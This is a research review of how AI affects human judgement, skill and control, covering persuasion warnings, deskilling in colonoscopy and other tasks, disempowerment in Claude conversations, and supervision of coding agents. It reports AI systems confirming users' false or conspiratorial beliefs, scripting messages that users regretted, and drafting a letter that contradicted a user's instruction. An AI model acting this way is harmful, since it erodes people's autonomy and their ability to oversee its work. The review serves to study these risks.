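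Warning people that a chatbot favours the political party they oppose can make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to change that belief in three rounds of conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points, or 23 per cent less, among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among people who also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw him pictured with a politician from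 that party.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a larger reduction in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Chatbots argued against people's views on housing and other political questions. Some participants first read a warning that such systems may have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about half. People who didn't read it moved only about eight points out of 100, so the reduction was modest in absolute terms. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

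| Experiment | What the AI did | What the warning told people | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Completed their sentences with a slant | The tool was biased | No reduction found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Promoted certain books | Which books were sponsored | Small reduction, possibly chance |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took their side in a quarrel | It might agree when they were wrong | No clear reduction |
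| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued against an economic belief | It was biased against their party | 23 to 28 per cent less |
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued against a political view | It might have a motive to persuade | 48 per cent less |

In both successful cases the AI argued against something people already believed, so they had a position to defend. DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts support this explanation, because people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. A flattering chatbot gives its user nothing to argue against, and someone choosing a novel may have no firm preference to protect. Autocomplete suggestions arrive while the writer is still working out what to say. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that such suggestions anchored writers' thoughts and affected which ideas felt natural to pursue next. A writer who knows the tool is biased may still have no opinion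 of her own to go back to.

The wording of the warning probably matters as well. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that AI systems may have some bias despite their designers' efforts. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, but it mentioned motives and manipulation. People may resist an AI more readily when they see it as an opponent or a salesman than when they see it as a tool with an accidental fault.

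The results may also conflict less than they seem to. If the autocomplete in the second experiment moved people by about half a point, a warning that removed a quarter of the effect would have changed the result by an eighth of a point. An experiment with 1,097 people spread over several groups could easily miss a change that small, though it is less likely to have missed a warning that halved the effect.

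The stronger political warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people less likely to give up misconceptions. Their chatbot presented the consensus among economists, whichever party that favoured. Without a warning, 34 per cent of the people who began with a strong misconception abandoned it completely, compared with 22 per cent after the stronger warning. If the economists are right, the warning led some people to rely on the chatbot too little. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether their warning also weakens the effect of useful advice.

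People had some sense here of how much they were being influenced. Those who had read a partisan warning rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and it had persuaded them less.

### Stockings, photographs and product reviews

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people often misjudge what influences them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often infer a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, rather than observe the actual one.

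People can defend choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes, by sleight of hand, the rejected one, and asked the volunteers to explain their choice. Volunteers detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

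Older technology has had similar effects. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, gave American volunteers biased information about two Australian politicians through answer boxes on a search page or a simulated voice assistant. The information substantially shifted their voting preferences, and when the bias was masked in simple ways, almost no one noticed it. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which the few people who spotted biased search results moved further towards the bias than those who missed it. This suggests that noticing a bias may not protect people from it, although people who read more closely may simply notice and absorb more.

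In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report an experiment similar to the one with the stockings. They had 278 people judge a camera, a dog lead and two other products from AI summaries and customers' reviews. The reading order mattered most, and the AI summary had more influence when it came first. People consistently called the reviews more helpful, though the summary had sometimes changed their judgement more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may rely on summaries without recognising it. But people who call the reviews more helpful aren't necessarily saying the reviews influenced them more, and whatever a shopper reads first has the most room to change her mind.

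None of this shows that people notice an AI's influence less than a person's. A fair test would give two groups the same biased advice, one from a person and the other from an AI, and ask both how much it had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces comes close, but it measured only the influence, not whether people noticed it. It suggests that people change their answers more readily when they think the advice comes from a machine. A widely used writing assistant could also push millions of people the same way, while one colleague's bias reaches only a few.

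Ben Newell and David Shanks have challenged the stockings result. If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and compared each one with the one before, their immediate reason for choosing may have been how the fabric felt, with position affecting them only indirectly. They would then have been right to say that position was not their reason. Similarly, a woman who is convinced by an AI's argument about school tests may sincerely say that the argument, not the assistant, changed her mind. Her reason is real, but she may overlook that the assistant showed her only the arguments on one side.

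### Leading questions, strong slants and short sessions

The wording of a question affects how much awareness researchers find. People tend to agree with survey statements, so asking whether suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" probably makes them look less aware of bias. Asking directly whether a chatbot was biased may make them look more aware, by giving them the idea. The answers can also be hard to interpret. In Salvi and colleagues' study, even people who had received a warning and seen the "Sponsored" labels scored an average of only 35 per cent for identifying the promoted books, largely because anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Some of those who reported no bias presumably knew that the chatbot was promoting books but did not regard open advertising as bias.

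The choice blindness method avoids leading questions, because the researcher only watches whether people object. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted it for text. Fifty people compared pairs of written responses and justified their preferences, and on some trials the researchers presented the rejected response as the one the participant had chosen. Such a test can show whether people recognise their own judgement, but not whether they know where it came from.

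Nearly all of these experiments also used a slant that the researchers had built in or deliberately strengthened. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong one to learn what such a tool could do, not what ordinary tools were doing. A weaker slant would probably influence people less, but it would also be harder to notice. The Stable Diffusion results show that an ordinary product can shift people's judgements without anyone intending it, at least for a few minutes.

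The sessions were also short. Jakesch and colleagues' participants finished in about six minutes on average, and most of the experiments measured attitudes soon after a single session. The effect may fade by the next day. Someone who uses the same assistant every morning might learn to recognise its slant, as she would with a newspaper, or she might gradually adjust to it until she no longer remembers what she thought before.

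## Studies of skill and judgement over weeks and months

A session of a few minutes can show that an AI changed someone's answer, but it can't show how using the AI every working day affects someone who stops practising the task. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this loss of practice in industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and an operator took over if they failed. An experienced operator could bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner kept overshooting. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who had only watched the controls for years might perform like a beginner when he had to take over. He would also struggle to tell whether an odd reading came from a fault in the plant or from misjudging his last adjustment. He would need more skill than average at that moment, because people usually have to take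 over when something unusual has gone wrong.

Operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. If so, a plant could seem safe until its older staff left. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

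### How a right to refuse becomes empty

Companies install automatic controls because the controls do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that they are working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when a computer makes complex decisions faster than anyone can follow. The operator can then only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and even this requires a good knowledge of the process.

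The loan officer could end up in the same position after five years of reading summaries. She would still have the formal authority to reject any recommendation, but if she could no longer tell from an applicant's documents who is likely to repay, she would be as likely to reject a good recommendation as a bad one. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, 19 out of every 20 rejections would be mistakes, and she would do better to accept every recommendation.

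This loss can make itself worse. In the earlier example, an officer who catches 80 per cent of errors should check if more than about 3 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. If she is so out of practice that she catches only 25 per cent, she should check only if more than 10 per cent are wrong. She therefore checks less and gets even less practice.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, similarly argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. It also calls deskilling the most visible way AI can harm a learner's development, because people do worse in assessments they used to pass. But the decline is visible only if someone still assesses them without the AI. In ordinary work, the AI's help can hide it.

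### Why there is so little evidence

To show that AI use causes people to lose a skill, researchers need to test the same people without AI more than once and compare them with similar people who never started using it. Comparing users with non-users at a single point in time is not enough. If drivers who rely on satellite navigation have a poor sense of direction, relying on it may have weakened that sense, or they may have started relying on it because their sense of direction was already poor.

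Studies that track skill and judgement over weeks or months are slow and expensive, and few exist. Sánchez (2026) searched four databases for *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, but relied on only one study of doctors' unaided skill after routine AI use. The search was not meant to be exhaustive, and it left out at least two later studies of the same medical procedure. Outside medicine, *Brainrot* (2026) describes a small experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who used generative AI over four months did worse on neural, linguistic and behavioural measures.

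### Colonoscopy in Poland

The study that Sánchez relied on concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of six points with a margin of error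 from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The trial randomised whether the AI was on, but not whether a patient came before or after its arrival, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

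There are other reasons for caution. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, to later patients having fewer adenomas, or to a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. About two-thirds of the fall in unaided detection came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, as would happen if an unusually good three months were followed by ordinary ones.

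*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises the published criticism, including the objection that secondary measures did not fall significantly, which it considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination did fall by 20 per cent, about the same proportion as the main result, although it varied too much between patients for the study to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a fall of almost half. Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which is a more serious gap because it might have shown whether the doctors had started to hurry.

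In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that "skill reallocation" may have occurred among the doctors. If a tool reliably looks for growths, doctors practise this less and can concentrate on other things, such as checking that they see the whole bowel lining. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as a source of hypotheses, not definite conclusions.

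### Later results from Norway and Japan

A larger study in Norway found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whereas the Polish study counted patients with adenomas of any size.

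| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Their rate afterwards was not clearly different from their initial rate when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. But about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

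Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The results may also differ because the studies used different measures. If doctors stopped noticing very small growths, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian rate might not. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

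The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a modest fall in detection would fit both. The Polish results are consistent with a fall of 11 to 47 per cent in the odds of detection, and the results for experienced Norwegian doctors are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 examinations of similar patients. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, and the others did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, though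 it noted that the research team included the system's developers and that no beginners took part. Every doctor could use both kinds of room, so the study cannot show how much they would have improved if the hospital had never bought the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team wrote more cautiously that studies of deskilling had differed too much for definite conclusions.

### Four weeks of spotting false news

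Doctors learn their skills over many years, and a newer skill might be easier to lose, or might never develop. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who discuss the news with a chatbot learn to spot false stories themselves. At the start of the study and again two and four weeks later, 67 people judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each one with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then they judged the headline again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

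Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But the study's headline finding is that when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. This does not by itself show a lasting loss of skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, is a better test of what they had retained. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance.

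Rani and colleagues attribute the sharper fall at least partly to short-term dependence or tiredness after each conversation. Tiredness alone does not explain why the results got worse from session to session, since the first session also ended with unaided judgements. But people may have become bored with the study, and the later sessions ended with six items instead of four. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so it can't separate these explanations. The evidence that the conversations did not teach people to spot false news is stronger than the evidence that they damaged an existing skill.

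Rani and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI had taught them to tell true information from false. Eighteen of them (27 per cent) began as sceptics and came to think that it had. The researchers describe this group as feeling more capable while getting worse. However, the decline they report is an average for all 67 people, so some of the 18 may have improved. The grouping was also rough, since the paper uses the same quotation from one participant as an example of both the "growing skeptics" and the "dependency developers". That participant admitted to being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, so at least one person had noticed their own passivity.

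### Lost skill, lower effort and changed standards

People may do worse without AI for reasons other than lost skill. Suppose the loan officer catches fewer forged payslips than she did two years ago. She may have forgotten what a forgery looks like, she may still know but no longer bother to look closely, or she may have decided that small discrepancies don't matter. A log showing experienced users approving more and more automatically would look much the same in each case.

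To tell a loss of effort from a loss of skill, the bank could give her a reason to try, such as a bonus for every forgery she finds in a one-day test without the software. If her results recover at once, she still had the skill. Researchers can also measure effort directly. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance during examinations with AI, as if they were waiting for it to mark something.

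Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured effort by how often people skipped problems. Their experiments lasted only about 15 minutes but, unlike the longer studies, had a randomly chosen comparison group without AI. In the second experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems, and some could ask GPT-5 for the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, people who had been given the chatbot solved 71 per cent and skipped 10 per cent, while the others solved 77 per cent and skipped 7 per cent. The difference in skipping could be due to chance, though it was larger and clearer in the first experiment.

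Skipping is an imperfect measure of effort, because people may skip problems they can't solve. It also explains only part of the gap. Of the problems they attempted, people who had been given the chatbot solved about 79 per cent and the others about 83 per cent. Adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that the chatbot group missed the practice the others got. Chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost as many as people without AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people's later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves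 than on how often they had asked for help.

To detect a changed standard, researchers must count both kinds of mistake. The loan officer might initially reject 80 of 100 bad applications and 20 of 100 good ones. If she later rejects 60 of the bad and still 20 of the good, she has become worse at telling them apart. If she rejects 60 of the bad but only 8 of the good, she can tell them apart as well as before but has become more lenient.

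The same reasoning helps with the news study. When people judged items straight after using the chatbot, their accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points over the four weeks, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed. If they had only become more willing to believe what they saw, they should have recognised more of the real items. They seem to have become worse at telling real from fake, at least in the few minutes after using the chatbot. The Polish figures are harder to interpret, because a doctor who decided that tiny growths were not worth removing would report fewer adenomas but just as many advanced ones. Asking the doctors to point out every growth in old recordings, and then to say which they would remove, would help separate the growths they no longer notice from those they choose to leave.

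Some judgements, such as whether a staff appraisal is too blunt, have no agreed right answer. A researcher could still ask a manager to grade her old appraisals again with the names and dates removed. If she now marks down appraisals she once praised, her standard has changed, though perhaps for good reasons.

Asking people how capable they feel is a poor substitute for such tests. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that the share who used AI for regular work rose from 19 to 65 per cent. The paper infers that skill eroded, and bases this partly on how confident people said they were. But people can also lose confidence because they discover that they had been overconfident.

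### When a lost skill leaves control intact

A sailor who relies on GPS instead of the stars still chooses the port and can see whether she has reached it. On the way, she can check her position against the coastline or a second receiver. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory, both at the outset and three years later. But people with a poor sense of direction can still tell when they have arrived in the wrong town.

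Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots, but the two carry different risks. A shopkeeper who can't do long division will still notice that a £4,000 bill for bread is wrong, and has time to find another calculator. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft immediately. Losing a skill therefore threatens a person's control if she needs that skill to recognise a bad result, or may need it before she can relearn it or get help. The loan officer can safely forget how to calculate monthly repayments by hand, but if she forgets how to judge whether an applicant's story fits his documents, she loses her grounds for disagreeing with the software.

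Colonoscopy is a harder case because the doctor can choose to remove only growths that she or the AI has detected, and a missed adenoma may give no sign for years. If she looks only where the software has drawn a box, the software determines which growths she considers. Patients could still benefit if the AI were always available and doctors found more growths with it than they used to find alone. The doctor's unaided skill would then matter mainly when the software failed or when a patient had a kind of growth that it tended to miss.

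Not everyone in an organisation needs to keep every skill. Bainbridge pointed out that operators can rely on calling a supervisor when something goes wrong only if the supervisor has stayed in practice. A bank could let most of its officers forget how to assess a loan from the original documents, as long as a few still did it every week and the others could recognise which files to pass to them.

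## What records and interviews show about everyday use

In studies of skill, doctors and volunteers did tasks that researchers had chosen to test their skills. Records of ordinary use show what people hand over to AI when nobody has set the task, including decisions that researchers would be unlikely to assign, such as how long to wait before answering a boyfriend's text. But these records rarely show what the same people would have decided alone.

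### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations instead of reading them themselves. Their definition of disempowerment covers a person's beliefs, value judgements and actions. Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

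A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7 per cent of the original set. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential: the risk that a conversation distorts what users believe, what they judge to be right, or what they do about something that matters to them. Finally, a model grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

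| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of her life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

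The most common severe rating, for distorted beliefs, applied to 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases. This assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like Claude and its users.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development. Software came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations, so the low overall rates partly reflect how much people use Claude for programming.

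These figures depend on the model's ratings, so one person checked them by rating 50 conversations on seven scales, which covered the three kinds of potential and four risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74 per cent of cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure is easy to reach because the scales have only four levels. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

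The severe rates are the least certain. Opus 4.5 gave about 1,140 conversations a severe rating for distorted beliefs, roughly one in 97 of those it rated. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations would probably not reveal such a rare error. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, the screening model also wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of those that deserved a moderate or severe rating on any scale. The comparison between topics is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

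### Messages people sent and regretted

The most common reason people risked acting against their values was that Claude had written something for them to use unchanged. In one group of conversations about romance, users repeatedly asked what to say, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. As far as the transcripts show, users sent these messages with few or no changes and came back for more. Other people asked for legal documents, break-up messages or answers for job interviews.

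Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs, within the same conversation, that a user had acted on a distortion. They found such signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270. In 0.048 per cent, or about 720, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately. Their comments, as the summarising model paraphrased them, included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

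The researchers searched for regret, among other signs, so this group does not show how often people in general regret such messages. People whose messages turned out well had little reason to come back and report it. The people in this group did notice that something had gone wrong, though only after sending their messages. Most of those who had acted on false beliefs never noticed anything wrong. Some had become convinced that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them and ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most went on believing it.

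A user can also send a message that contradicts her decision without regretting it, perhaps because she hasn't noticed the difference. Yang (2026) tested this with 360 people in *When History Overrides Intent*. In one condition, the assistant relied on its earlier exchanges with the user and wrote a letter suspending an arrangement when the instruction was to cancel it. Three-quarters of the people in that condition sent the letter. Many may have decided that suspension was good enough, but 11 of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. A log would record every sent letter as a completed task.

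Some users know that they rely on Claude too much and carry on. In one group of emotionally attached users, about half themselves called the habit a problem. In its summary of the research, Anthropic also stresses that people actively ask for scripts and verdicts, and that Claude goes along with them more than it pushes them. A woman who asks for a script probably knows that she is getting one, but she may not notice how much of her writing Claude has done in total. She might be happy to have help with each of sixty messages and still be dismayed to learn that she had written none of them.

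Most people seem to keep more of the work for themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of its usage data. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of about 250,000 conversations, and that they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Over half the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, which is more than earlier research had suggested. Claude again classified the conversations, and it could not see what people did with text they copied out of the chat.

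### What a transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues call what they measured "potential" because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values. They compare it to visiting a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor has the potential to disempower the patient, but doesn't do so if he acts as she would want. Similarly, a shy man who asks Claude to word an apology to his brother may finally say what he has wanted to say for years.

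A transcript also doesn't show what the user would have written alone or after calling her sister, and measuring effective control requires that comparison. People asked friends to draft their texts long before chatbots existed, and friends also call someone's boyfriend a narcissist after hearing one side of the story. Nobody has rated a million conversations between friends, so it is unclear whether Claude's users defer to it more than they would have deferred to a friend.

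The method can miss real losses. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a person asked for one script in December or one every day. Someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so, and someone fully convinced by a distortion has no reason to complain. The researchers therefore treat their figures for people who acted on a distortion as a probable lower bound.

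The scale for treating the AI as an authority can also count harmless conversations. It was meant to find users who submitted to Claude, but it also picked up many who made Claude call them "Master". The summaries have a bias too. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool that writes them sometimes "assumes the worst", partly because its instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly. It adds that the problem is worst when the model must name a fault in every conversation. Sharma and colleagues avoided that by allowing a rating of "none" and summarising only conversations that the model had already rated, but the lurid tone of some summaries may still come partly from the instructions.

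Users who treated Claude as an authority, or who were attached to it, more often showed signs of having acted on a distortion. The link may be real, but the same model judged both the risk factors and the signs of action from the same transcript. A remark such as "tell me what to do" could raise a user's scores for both deference and handing over decisions, so the two would be correlated even if deference caused nothing.

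### A rising rate and higher approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent.

This rise could have happened without anyone giving up more control. Suppose 1,000 people send feedback, of whom 400 are complaining about wrong answers and 40 have conversations with moderate or severe potential. If a better model halves the complaints, only 800 people send feedback, and the same 40 people with the same conversations go from 4 to 5 per cent of the total. Sharma and colleagues list this among several possible explanations. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss painful subjects, or more vulnerable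 people may have begun to send feedback. The increase came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the releases alone are unlikely to explain it. People also talked more about high-risk topics such as relationships, but the rate rose within those topics too.

None of this evidence follows the same people over time. Sharma and colleagues did find some escalation within single conversations. Where Claude confirmed doubtful beliefs, most conversations became more extreme as the user built on each confirmation. Requests for moral verdicts and scripts mostly stayed at the same level.

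Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values, but it stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief. This fits the idea that people often notice when they have acted badly but not when they have come to believe something false. The first result may have a simpler explanation, which is that people like getting what they asked for, and some of their requests were reasonable.

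Training a model on such ratings might lead it to take over more of its users' decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a decision, then selected the replies that the scoring model rated highest. Selecting these replies did not make disempowering replies much more common, which is somewhat reassuring about this particular scoring model, but it did not make them much rarer either.

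### From approving each step to stepping in

A person who asks a chatbot to write a message still has to send it herself, but an AI agent can take actions for her, such as sending emails, editing files or running programs. Most of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who adopted them early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default at the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action, but she could switch on automatic approval.

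New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

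The growth in automatic approval could mean that people give up control as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers another reading, that they stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble and step in when they see it. The increase in interruptions supports this reading, but less strongly than it seems to, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. Total intervention can therefore fall even as interruptions rise. For example, if a turn contains five requests for approval and a new user refuses 3 per cent of them, she would refuse something in about 14 per cent of turns, on top of the 5 per cent in which she interrupts. An experienced user who has switched off the requests and interrupts in 9 per cent of turns would step in about half as often.

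Less intervention might also be a sensible response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, since they liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Data from outside the company shows developers still using their own judgement when they work with coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5 per cent of turns, but in another 45.7 per cent they afterwards corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. They discarded or rewrote much of the agents'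 code, and only 59 per cent of it ended up in the saved version.

In 41 per cent of the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, a coding agent wrote practically all of the saved code, a practice known as vibe coding. That share rose from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in later months. Developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 56 per cent when they wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers point out that the agent's work may have been better or the developers may have looked less closely.

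The security results favour the second explanation. Vibe coding introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per saved line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote with the agent. A developer can see a misplaced button and ask the agent to fix it, but a program that lets strangers read its database may look normal. The comparison is limited because an automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities and developers may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects. Developers who opt in to public logging may also differ from other users.

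The division of labour looks much like the one Licklider wanted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, so novices are not the only ones who delegate extensively. But "how" can cover a lot. A shop owner who asks for a customer login page has decided what to build, but the agent may decide how safely to store the passwords.

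People must also be able to see a problem in time to step in. In a separate sample of individual actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex, although Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of all actions were irreversible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 695 reported incidents, also found that what a person could see, stop or undo depended not only on the model but on how much the agent did between the points where the person was involved. In some cases, supervision had lapsed while the system was still working as expected, which is how automation complacency begins.

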